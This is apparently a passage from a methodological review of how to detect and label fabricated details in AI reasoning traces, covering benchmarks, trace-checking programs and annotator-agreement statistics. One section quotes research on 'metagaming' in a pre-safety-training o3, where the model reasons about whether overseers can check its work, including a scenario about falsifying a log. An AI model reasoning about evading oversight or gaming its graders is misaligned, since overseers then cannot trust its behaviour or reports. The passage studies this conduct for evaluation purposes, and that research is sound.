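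If the answer was wrong, the larger model looked for the first sentence that made the reasoning go wrong. If that sentence contradicted the problem or an earlier step, the larger model recorded a context conflict. If the sentence was false in itself, the larger model rewrote it as a separate question. For example, "If a+b=5 and ab=6, then a²+b²=11" becomes "If a+b=5 and ab=6, what is a²+b²?" The small model then answered this question by itself. If its answer was wrong, the original error counted as missing knowledge. If its answer was right (13 in this example), the error counted as induced by the trace.

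The researchers repeated the classification of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's traces with a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Result | Judged by Qwen3-235B-A22B | Judged by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Context conflict | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| False statement, wrong again when asked separately | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| False statement, right when asked separately | 22.8% | 21.0% |

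The figure of nearly 70% comes from the first judge's results, in which errors induced by the trace made up 22.8 of the 33.7 percentage points of failures. In the second judge's results, the share is 59%. Trace-induced errors were the most common type in both sets of results, but similar totals don't show that the judges picked the same sentences.

The test leaves out many invented details. It skips every trace with a correct answer, so it would exclude the Orchard Clinic trace. It also includes only one error from each failed trace, and only an error that made the later reasoning go wrong. The 70% therefore can't serve as an estimate for invented details in general.

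The "facts" here are also mostly steps in a calculation. In one trace that Hu and colleagues print, the model lists the eleven proper divisors of 220 correctly but adds them up to 304 instead of 284. Under the six labels, that is a reasoning error. If the model can do the sum when asked separately, it may have made a slip in the trace, which is a different problem from misremembering a date.

Asking the question only once in isolation can make it seem that the trace caused a mistake that happened by chance. If a model gets a step right 70% of the time, with or without a trace around it, then after it makes a mistake in a trace, a single repeat of the question will still produce the right answer 70% of the time. The rewritten question may also be easier, since it gathers all the necessary information in one place. It would be more convincing to ask the question several times in isolation,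 have the model continue several times from the same point in the original trace, and compare the error rates.

Hu and colleagues found separate evidence that surrounding text can cause mistakes. They had a model add irrelevant statements to school math problems without changing the answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's fell from 94.8% to 81.5%. Some of the drop could come from additions that accidentally changed a problem, but the result makes it plausible that a model's own digressions also reduce its accuracy.

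A wrong reply to the separate question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counts as known only if the model answers each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of eight attempts, excluding replies too vague to grade.

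Two of the four questions reverse the direction of the fact. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Gemini-3 and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. A model may therefore fail a single question because of its wording, so a study needs several phrasings to identify missing knowledge.

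A related test is to compare a trace with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Hu and colleagues used this test in training, giving more credit to steps that agreed with other attempts. Errors induced by the trace fell from 22.8% of problems to 16.9%. Comparing attempts can expose occasional slips, but not a false claim that the model repeats every time, so it can't replace checking against an outside reference.

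### Check claims by computation

A program can check some claims exactly. For example, a chemistry model may write that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, which is a *functional group* (a cluster of atoms that affects how the molecule reacts). Software can search a graph of the molecule's atoms and bonds for the pattern that defines the group. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* to check traces from four reasoning models on twelve kinds of task, including producing a molecule from a written description.

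A program uses a list of group names and synonyms to find the claims. It labels a claim fabricated only if the group is absent from all the evidence relevant to the task, which may include the input, the correct answer and the model's own molecule. In one trace, the model Chem-R described nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none, then gave the correct molecule as its answer.

Li and colleagues also followed one model through successive stages of training, analyzing 16,107 responses at each stage. They measured the share of claimed groups that were fabricated, counting each kind of group once per response.

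| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After training on chemistry examples with written reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded answers (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning that also rewarded verified claims (Chem-R-Faithful) | 4.3% |

The model fabricated claims even before any chemistry-specific training. Rewarding right answers barely changed the fabrication rate, as expected, since that reward ignores the content of the trace. In the last stage, the model earned a reward for a right answer only if the checker found no fabricated claims in the trace, and the rate fell sharply.

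The 4.3% figure warrants some caution because the same checker supplied the reward and measured the result, and the researchers trained the final model only once. The model may also have learned to write its answer early as a shortcut. The share of responses with the complete answer already in the trace rose from 14% to 22%, and because the model's answer can count as support for a claim, writing it early makes it easier to produce claims that pass. A claim that matches a wrong answer can also pass, though an annotator following the rule that a model's own text is never a source would reject it.

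One author reviewed 257 extracted claims and confirmed that the program had extracted 249 correctly. The review didn't measure how many claims the program missed. If the model described a group in words that weren't on the list, the claim wouldn't count toward the reward or the measurement.

False claims were almost unrelated to wrong answers in this study. When Chem-R produced molecules from 3,300 descriptions, 41% of its answers were exactly right, and about 31% of those came with at least one fabricated group. The average fabrication score was 6.4 for right answers and 6.8 for wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

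The chemistry results may differ from those on the trivia questions because a chemistry prompt contains much of the information the model needs. Li and colleagues tested this on 669 correct responses from Chem-R. Replacing the functional groups named in the trace with wrong ones made 5.1% of the answers wrong, while the same kind of change to the prompt made 41.3% wrong.

In most subjects, a program can't check this much of a trace, but a partial check can still save work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines whether numbers in papers written by AI agents can be traced to the agents' recorded results. A fixed program certified some of the numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own verdicts. In held-out papers, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. Among numbers that the program couldn't certify, Claude's "traceable" verdicts were right only 80% of the time. The study recommends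 letting the program certify what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review.

### Ask about things that don't exist

A model that answers every question confidently will sometimes be right by guessing. Researchers can estimate how often it claims to remember things it can't by asking about items that have no record. Brilli and Georgila (2026) included such items in a test of Claude Opus 5 in *Identity or Evidence?*. They suspected that the model was answering a set of medical questions from memory instead of from the evidence in the prompt.

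Each question named a gene and a disease and asked whether a drug programme linking them had advanced beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. The prompt also contained a dossier of genetic evidence. The model was right 78.3% of the time with the dossier and 83.6% without it. When the researchers kept the dossier but replaced the names with meaningless codes, accuracy fell to 53.1%, about what a model would get by always choosing the more common outcome. Hiding the names also removes useful biological context, so this drop alone doesn't show that the model remembered the outcomes.

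Brilli and Georgila therefore removed the dossier and the prediction task, and asked the model what the record contained, with "UNKNOWN" as an allowed answer. The model reported recognising 73.4% of the 286 pairs in the benchmark, 37.5% of 32 real pairs from outside clinical development, and 6.3% of 32 absent pairs. The low rate for absent pairs suggests that the model didn't claim to recognise everything. However, 6.3% of 32 is only two pairs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 20%.

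The researchers also asked the model how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair. Knowledge of biology might help a model guess whether a drug succeeded, but it wouldn't reveal how many entries this database contained. Across 218 numerical replies, the model's counts rose with the true counts (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly). The pattern held among pairs of similar prominence, which makes it less likely that the model was just giving higher numbers for famous genes.

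This is good evidence that the model had access to recorded information, but it doesn't show where any particular answer came from. Whether the model reported recognising a pair had no clear association with its predictions. A recall probe can therefore support a claim about a set of questions, but the origin of a single detail in a trace remains uncertain.

A larger set of absent items allows a more precise estimate. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 such items by recombining parts of real names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models gave an explanation instead of declining in 33.4% of cases when asked what the items meant, but their failure rate was 16.2% when asked whether the items existed. A question that presupposes an item exists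 therefore makes invention more likely, so a recall probe should use the same wording for real and absent items.

The test needs real items because a model can do well on absent ones by declining every question. Jung and Gonen found that models that often declined questions about absent items also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Some of the invented names have a guessable meaning. A model that explains "hemophilia lymphoma" from its parts may be interpreting the phrase, but the benchmark counts any explanation as a hallucination.

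Characters and places from fiction are a poor substitute for newly invented items. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models have probably seen many of them in training. A model that recognises a fictional city may be recalling text it was trained on.

A probe should also score the details that accompany a correct answer. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four leading models about 1,300 past events from a prediction market. A model could say it didn't recognise the event, but if it claimed to remember, it had to give at least two supporting details. Answers scored 0 for a wrong outcome, 0.5 for a right outcome with clear factual errors in the explanation, and 1 for a right outcome with no such errors. In one example, a model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won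 an Emmy but dated the ceremony September 22 instead of September 15.

The middle score reveals such errors only if the grader looks for them. Bhaskara and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 with web search as the grader and told it to flag an error only when highly confident, which protects true details from mistaken corrections. They also told it to ignore dates that are wrong by days rather than months or years, so the incorrect Emmy date would probably receive full marks.

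## Check claims about the user, earlier turns and the model's own training

Models also write claims about their own situation, such as what the user wants, what happened earlier in the conversation, which policy applies and how someone will grade the answer. A web search can't verify most of these claims. The right check depends on whether the evidence is available to anyone with the transcript, only to the developer, or to nobody.

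### Sort the claims by who holds the evidence

Suppose the Orchard Clinic trace had contained the sentences below. The memo and the question are still the whole of the supplied context.

| Claim in the trace | Who holds the evidence | Check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user asked for a one-word answer" | Anyone with the transcript | Read the user's messages | Fabricated |
| "I told the user earlier that the clinic is small" | Anyone with the transcript | Read the earlier turns | Fabricated, because there are none |
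| "The developer's instructions in this prompt forbid naming staff" | Anyone with the transcript | Read the whole prompt | Fabricated, because there are none |
| "My training policy forbids naming staff" | Only the developer, unless it has published the policy | Read the published policy or ask the developer | Unverifiable without an answer |
| "The grader takes off points for long answers" | Only the developer | Ask for the grading instructions | Unverifiable without an answer |
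| "I saw this memo in training" | Only the developer | Ask for a search of the training data | Unverifiable without an answer |
| "I nearly answered no before I started writing" | Nobody | None | Unverifiable |

An annotator can use a transcript to settle a claim only if it is complete, including the developer's instructions, the tool results and any stored notes that the model read. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers not to show raw traces to end users, partly because the traces might reveal rules from the developer's instructions. A rule that looks invented to the user may therefore be real. If the annotator can't confirm that the transcript is complete, a rule that appears in the trace but not in the transcript is unverifiable.

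Outsiders can check some claims about a model's training only after the developer discloses the evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders in some training runs accidentally had access to the models' reasoning traces, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Before those disclosures, an outsider who found "the grader can read this" in a trace could not have checked whether it was true. Even now, the outsider would need to know which training run the trace came from.

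"Unverifiable" is the only correct label when a trace states a detail as fact, the transcript can't confirm or refute it, and nobody who could has done so. This holds however plausible or confident the statement sounds. A guess stated as a guess, such as "the grader may prefer short answers", doesn't need this label.

Claims about what the user wants need some care because the annotator usually can't ask the user. "The user said she is in a hurry" is a claim about the transcript, and it is fabricated if she didn't say so. "The user is in a hurry" could be an inference from her messages. If it doesn't follow from them, and the trace doesn't present it as something she said, it is unverifiable.

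### MirageBench: unsupported claims about users

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models make claims about users that go beyond the evidence. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three things the user has said. One invented user works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a coffee.

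Twelve models completed six tasks for each persona. They wrote a dating profile and a recommendation letter, planned a weekend away, chose a birthday gift, described the user's home, and suggested what stresses the user most. Claude Opus 4.7 then extracted and labelled 143,616 claims from the final outputs only, so the results may not apply to reasoning traces.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Average share of claims |
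|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | A user who went climbing enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | A user who watched anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in what the user said | A climber with a cat wants to meet someone adventurous | 31.1% |

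Sun and colleagues count the last two labels together as *over-inference*. The rate averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. It also varied by task, from 27.0% for gifts to 57.8% for descriptions of the home.

These rates are probably higher than they would be under the six labels, for two reasons. First, some tasks call for a guess. If a user asks what the model thinks their home looks like, a response that presents its description as a guess makes no factual claim. Second, the judge excluded the user's request from the evidence, so when a user asked for a weekend itinerary, "The user is planning a weekend trip" could count as fabricated. Under the six labels, the request is part of the supplied context and supports that claim. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is an upper bound for tasks of this kind.

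The setting also matters. When the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three statements, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect.

To validate the judge, one person labelled 400 claims, 100 for each of the judge's labels, without seeing its verdicts. The person's labels matched the judge's on 89.8% of claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.863. They matched on 95.0% of claims, with a kappa of 0.900, when the comparison was only whether a claim was an over-inference at all.

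The disagreements mostly went one way. The annotator considered 14 of the 100 "reasonable" claims to be over-inferences, but accepted only six of the 100 "stereotype" claims and none of the "fabricated" ones. Applying these rates to the average mix of labels gives:

0.14 × 32.5% + 0.94 × 10.5% + 1.00 × 31.1% ≈ 45.5%

By this annotator's standard, the average over-inference rate would therefore be about four points higher than the judge's. The study had only one annotator, and a second might have been more lenient.

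Asking a model to check its own claims about a user is a poor substitute for an outside judge. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims as over-inferences, while the judge flagged 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its claims, while the judge flagged 43.1%. Across the twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, although with so few models this could be chance. Self-checks were more useful for comparing responses from the same model, and for most models they indicated fairly well which responses had the most over-inference.

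*CUE-Mem* (2026) tested a different kind of evidence, such as objects in shared photos and background sounds in voice messages. In some of its failure cases, models filled a gap in the evidence with a stereotype about the user's occupation or a plausible but wrong preference.

### Earlier turns

The annotator checks a claim about an earlier turn by reading that turn. Researchers can also test a model's memory of a conversation with matched questions. In an example from *MemArena* (2026), Alice has mentioned the time of an appointment but not its cost. The model should answer a question about the time and decline one about the cost.

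Asking the model who said something is less reliable. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families could tell supplied words from their own. The model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to identify the second word as external or internal.

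When the question came immediately, every model correctly identified all of its own words. Llama 3.3 70B also correctly identified at least 94.4% of the supplied words, but Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% of them when each trial spanned several turns. Some errors began before the question about the word's source, when the model failed to repeat the supplied word.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 words before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76.3% of supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. Their overall accuracy was about 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On average, the models said most words of either kind had been supplied. Llama 3.3 70B was much better than the others at telling the two kinds apart. With feedback after each answer, average accuracy was about 57% for both kinds.

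The task used isolated words, so it is weak evidence of how well models track sources in a long trace. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default setting. If some conversations exceeded that limit, the model no longer had access to the earliest words, and part of the drop in accuracy would come from missing text. An annotator with the full transcript can look up who wrote each word.

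### Notes that an agent writes to itself

Some agents keep written notes between attempts at a task, so a detail invented in one trace can carry over to later attempts. In the Reflexion system, an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) analyses old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo using this system on household tasks in a text-based simulation.

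The agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of the simulated environments. In 16 of these, at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 environments named the task's object. In one case, the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections referred to a tomato and a microwave.

A result of exactly zero is extreme enough that the comparison itself needs checking. The researchers took each target object from the name of a game file, so if the files and logs were out of order, accurate reflections would look invented. The agent reportedly solved 12 of the 16 environments in fewer than ten attempts, which seems unlikely if its notes always described the wrong object. However, a summary in the same study contradicts that figure, counting none of the 16 as solved within ten attempts. Reading the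 target from the task description inside each log would avoid the possible mismatch.

Dixit and colleagues also reran the 16 environments with the notes deleted before every attempt. The agent solved two on its first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The two successes suggest that false notes can do harm. But the original logs list fewer than ten attempts for ten of those 14 environments, so the notes may have helped in those cases, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

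The problem may be largely specific to an old model. With GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, although the agent still solved only two environments. When the researchers gave the original model a list of its failed actions, extracted by a program, 134 of 156 reflections named the right object. However, the new prompt repeated the task description, so the model could have copied the name from there. A reflection can also name the right object and still misdescribe what went wrong.

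Models can also make false notes about the user. In a small test with two personas, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one persona and kept that entry after the persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt told models to remove an entry only if a new message directly contradicted it, which made the profiles more likely to grow.

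Such notes become part of the supplied context in later turns, so a program that looks for copied text will find a match. An annotator therefore has to record who wrote each note. "My notes describe an urban professional" accurately reports the notes. "The user told me she is an urban professional" is fabricated if she never said so, and is also marked *inherited* because the invented detail came from an earlier note.

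### Policies

A model may cite a policy that isn't in the prompt because it learned the policy in training. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5* safety documentation that reasoning allows its models to follow "specific guidelines and model policies we've set". An annotator can check a cited rule against any policies the developer has published, but a rule missing from them could still come from unpublished training material.

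This makes it hard to prove that a model has cited a policy that doesn't exist. *When a reasoning model uses CoT as a tool*, a post about stress-testing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, attributes a refusal to "invented policy violations". Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read the entire prompt and confirm that a rule isn't in it, but only OpenAI could confirm that it wasn't in the model's training either.

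A claim that the user has broken a policy is often easier to check than whether the policy exists. Suppose a trace contains the claims that policy forbids giving out patients' addresses and that the user asked for one. A reviewer may be unable to verify the policy, but can check the transcript for the request.

### Graders and oversight

Claims about grading are the hardest to label. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a version of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's scenario.

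The published excerpts cover several test scenarios and come with links to the full prompts. They omit some text, so an annotator would need the complete traces to assign final labels, but they still show which details outsiders can check.

| Scenario | Words in the trace | What an outsider can check | What only the researchers can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiz with instructions not to use code | "The directive is to not write code" | The prompt contains this instruction | Nothing further |
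| The same quiz | "they will see I executed code" | The researchers later published the trace, so they did read it | Whether anyone was monitoring the model at the time |
| An impossible coding task | "there could be hidden tests not visible" | This is an open guess | Whether hidden tests existed |
| A survey on seeking power, with a copy for a safety board | "This indicates they can't check" | Whether this follows from the instructions | Whether anyone compared the two sets of answers |
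| A log that the model is under pressure to falsify | "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability" | This is an open guess | How the researchers scored the response |

Many statements about graders are guesses, hedged with words such as "may", "might" and "maybe". Counting every mention of an unseen grader as an invented detail would greatly overstate the fabrication rate.

Other statements imply that a grader exists. In the survey scenario, the model wrote "we only care about grade for this conversation". OpenAI did not use these alignment tests in the training run under study, so the claim is probably false if "grade" means a score used in training. But the researchers did check whether the model falsified its answers, so its output was graded in some sense. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, which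 makes it hard to tell which meaning applies.

The name "Redwood" raises the same difficulty. The evaluation group METR observed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but wrongly attributed it to organisations such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are less sure that this is a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, it used the word more often than "OpenAI". The attribution is false if "Redwood" means the organisation, but it may be correct if the word is shorthand for safety testing in general.

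Some traces also mention similar tasks that the model had supposedly seen before, with names such as "PharmaQualityBot". Schoen and Nitishinskaya call these tasks "potentially hallucinated". OpenAI might be able to check whether they existed by searching its training tasks. Without the results of that search, an outsider can only label the claim unverifiable.

The researchers knew which scenarios were tests and which conversations came from ordinary use. If a trace from real traffic stated "this is a test", OpenAI could therefore label the claim false, which someone with only the transcript often couldn't do. In samples of that traffic, manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

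The researchers had more trouble working out what situation the model thought it was in. In some scenarios, they struggled to tell even whether it thought it was in training. As training went on, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to outside oversight, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. An LLM judge that reads such words literally could easily mislabel them.

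One published transcript has prompted a dispute about what counts as metagaming. The model had to decide whether a piece of text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". It reasoned at length about where the question came from, tried to recall the dataset, and gave the wrong answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya include the transcript among cases where the trace doesn't directly show why the model behaved as it did.

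Critics see the same reasoning as a normal response to an unclear question. They argue that it makes sense to ask who wrote the question and why, because the right answer depends on what its author meant. They also object that the definition of metagaming depends on a task boundary that may exist only in the author's mind. The researchers' own description of the traces doesn't rule out this view. On the LessWrong page for *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of the researchers describes the reasoning as compatible with "many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted as it did.

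An annotator checking for fabricated details doesn't have to settle this dispute, because speculating about a question's author isn't a fabrication, whether or not it counts as metagaming. The annotator can check a model's claim that the question comes from a particular dataset by looking for it there. But the annotator can't verify a model's claim to remember seeing the dataset in training, even after finding the question, since that shows only that the dataset exists.

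## Test whether the annotations are reliable

Two people can read the same trace under the same guidelines and still label it differently. If this happens often, the fabrication rate depends on who did the labelling as well as on the model. The usual check is to have two annotators label the same claims separately and measure how often they agree. Low agreement makes the fabrication rate unreliable, but high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because both annotators can make the same mistake.

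### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of claims to which both annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one label is far more common than the rest. Two annotators who marked every claim "grounded" without reading any of them would agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random while using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance.

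Suppose two annotators, A and B, each label 100 claims as fabricated or not. In both cases below they disagree on eight claims.

| Case | Both say fabricated | Only A | Only B | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication is rare | 8 | 4 | 4 | 84 | 92% | 0.62 |
| Fabrication is common | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |

In the first case, each annotator marks 12 claims as fabricated. By chance, they would both say "fabricated" with probability 0.12 × 0.12 and both say "not fabricated" with probability 0.88 × 0.88, so:

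chance agreement = 0.12² + 0.88² ≈ 0.789

kappa = (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.62

In the second case, each annotator marks 50 claims, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.84.

When one label is rare, chance alone produces a lot of agreement on the common label. That leaves less room for agreement beyond chance, so the same eight disagreements lower kappa more. The lower kappa reflects a real difference that matters in a study that counts fabrications. When annotator A calls a claim fabricated, B agrees 8 times out of 12 in the first case and 46 times out of 50 in the second.

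Kappa also becomes unstable when a label is very rare. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied whether models notice impossible statistics in their sources. One author and an LLM judge separately labelled the same 100 reasoning traces. The author found three traces that mentioned a source's conflict of interest, and the judge found one of those three and no others. They agreed on 98% of the traces, yet kappa was only 0.49. Kappa would have been 0 if the judge had missed that one trace too, and about 0.80 if it had found one more of the three.

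Cohen's kappa compares exactly two annotators. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups, and so does Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows missing labels. Lee and colleagues used alpha to measure agreement on the types of passages in traces. Rare labels still affect both Fleiss' kappa and alpha. For the first case above, alpha is also about 0.62.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement on eight labels for what a passage does, such as extracting information from the problem or recalling a formula or definition. Three people labelled each of 84 passages, and kappa was 0.67. At least two of the three agreed on 81 passages (96%), but that figure looks better than the kappa mainly because it doesn't require the third person to agree. GPT-5, which labelled the rest of the data, matched the majority label on 64 of the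 84 passages.

### Agreement varies by label

A single reliability figure for the whole scheme can hide an unreliable label. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) labelled reasoning traces on questions that test for social stereotypes. Their label "outside topical knowledge" marks traces that use knowledge about the topic from outside the question, such as the common symptoms of COVID-19. It is similar to the label for recalled facts in the six-label scheme. Another label covers outside knowledge about demographic groups.

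Two authors labelled 12 traces and measured their agreement, then refined the instructions and measured it again on the same 12. Later they compared an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, with human labels on about 100 traces. The table gives kappa at each stage.

| Label | Two people, first attempt | Two people, refined instructions | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
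| Assumption about a group | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Overthinking | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Reflection on the task itself | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Acknowledgement of possible bias | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Outside topical knowledge | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Unresolved | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The perfect scores in the third column are weak evidence that the instructions work, because the annotators had already used those 12 traces to revise the instructions. The scores mostly show that the annotators could resolve their disagreements about those traces, so a fair test of the instructions needs new ones.

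The judge did much worse with topical knowledge than with demographic knowledge. Ramineni and colleagues describe its agreement on the topical label as "moderate", but a kappa of 0.30 is only "fair" on the widely used Landis and Koch scale, and the judge was right on just 64% of traces. This may be because a remark about a social group is easy to notice, while almost any piece of common sense could count as knowledge about a topic. A researcher who used this judge to count traces with outside facts would get a usable figure for demographic knowledge but a doubtful one for topical knowledge.

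Accuracy alone can make annotations look more reliable than they are. For the label "unresolved", the judge matched the human labels on 77% of traces, but kappa was 0.07, meaning agreement was barely better than chance. Ramineni and colleagues dropped this label and one other for that reason.

### Look at who disagrees in which direction

The counts used to calculate kappa show whether one annotator applies a label more freely than the other, but kappa alone does not. Pradhan and Goley publish these counts for all five of their labels, which describe how a trace treats one particular source.

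| The trace ... | Both | Judge only | Human only | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| endorses the source | 87 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0.74 |
| discounts the source | 5 | 2 | 1 | 92 | 0.75 |
| notes a conflict of interest | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 | 0.49 |
| questions the source | 13 | 8 | 11 | 68 | 0.46 |
| defers to the source | 52 | 27 | 2 | 19 | 0.39 |

The judge found deference in 79 traces and the human in 54. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge saw deference and the human did not, so the two seem to have a similar idea of deference but differ on how much is needed to apply the label. Given these totals, kappa could not have exceeded 0.48 even if the judge had flagged every trace the human did. A sharper definition might fix the disagreement. Pradhan and Goley leave the deference label out of their main claims.

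The judge marked "questions the source" in 21 traces and the human marked it in 24, but they agreed on only 13. An estimate of how often models question a source would be about right, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but a list of the traces in which it happens would be unreliable. Pradhan and Goley infer from these counts that the judge is conservative and that their reported rates are probably a lower bound. However, the human alone marked 11 traces and the judge alone marked 8, a difference too small to support that inference.

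So a difference in thresholds does more harm to a rate than scattered disagreement does, but less harm to individual labels. The check on MirageBench found a mild difference in thresholds, with one person somewhat stricter than the judge about claims concerning users.

### Correcting a model's labels is not independent labelling

Labelling long traces by hand is slow, so researchers sometimes have a model propose labels and a person correct them. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) used both this method and independent labelling in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*. Ten models had tried to predict 80 adolescents' questionnaire answers from their private Instagram messages. The researchers then labelled every sentence in 204 of the models' reasoning traces by its function, such as locating or interpreting evidence.

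Two people independently labelled 40 traces, which contained 6,658 sentences. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.865 on the main function of each sentence and 0.753 on an optional second label. The second label covers the cases most relevant to grounding, such as a sentence that attributes a feeling to the adolescent without enough evidence.

For the other 164 traces, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the labels, and one person reviewed them all and changed those that seemed wrong. Kappa between the proposed and final labels was 0.91. This is higher than the agreement between the two people, but it measures how closely the reviewer kept to the model's proposals. A reviewer who accepted every proposal without reading it would have produced a kappa of 1. Even a careful reviewer may accept a reasonable-looking label that they would not have chosen if they had labeled the trace from scratch. Ding and colleagues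 sensibly call the figure "workflow concordance" and report it separately from the independent agreement.

To protect the adolescents' privacy, a program replaced quotations from the messages with short descriptions, and no researcher read the messages themselves. The annotators could judge whether a sentence cited a message, but they couldn't check whether that message existed, so the figures also don't measure how often details were invented.

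### A different classifier can give a different result

Even a consistent judge may not measure what its user intends. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much this can matter for process faithfulness. Twelve open-weight models answered questions with a planted hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, then ran three classifiers on each trace to check whether the model had acknowledged the hint.

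| Classifier | What counts as acknowledging the hint | Faithful traces |
|---|---|---|
| 38 text patterns | A phrase such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then three LLM judges | A matching phrase, or a majority vote of the judges where no pattern matched | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The gap was much wider for some hints. When the hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the combined method rated 97.3% of traces faithful and Sonnet rated 53.9% faithful. The combined method alone rated 883 traces faithful, and Sonnet alone rated two faithful. Kappa was 0.06, close to the maximum of 0.064 possible with those totals. The two classifiers therefore differ almost entirely in how strict they are. Many traces mention the hint, but Sonnet often classified the mention as playing no part in the reasoning.

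For hints about the grader, the two classifiers disagreed about 543 of the 2,829 traces. Their rates were still close, at 80.6% and 77.7%, because similar numbers of disagreements ran in each direction and mostly cancelled out.

The choice of classifier also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

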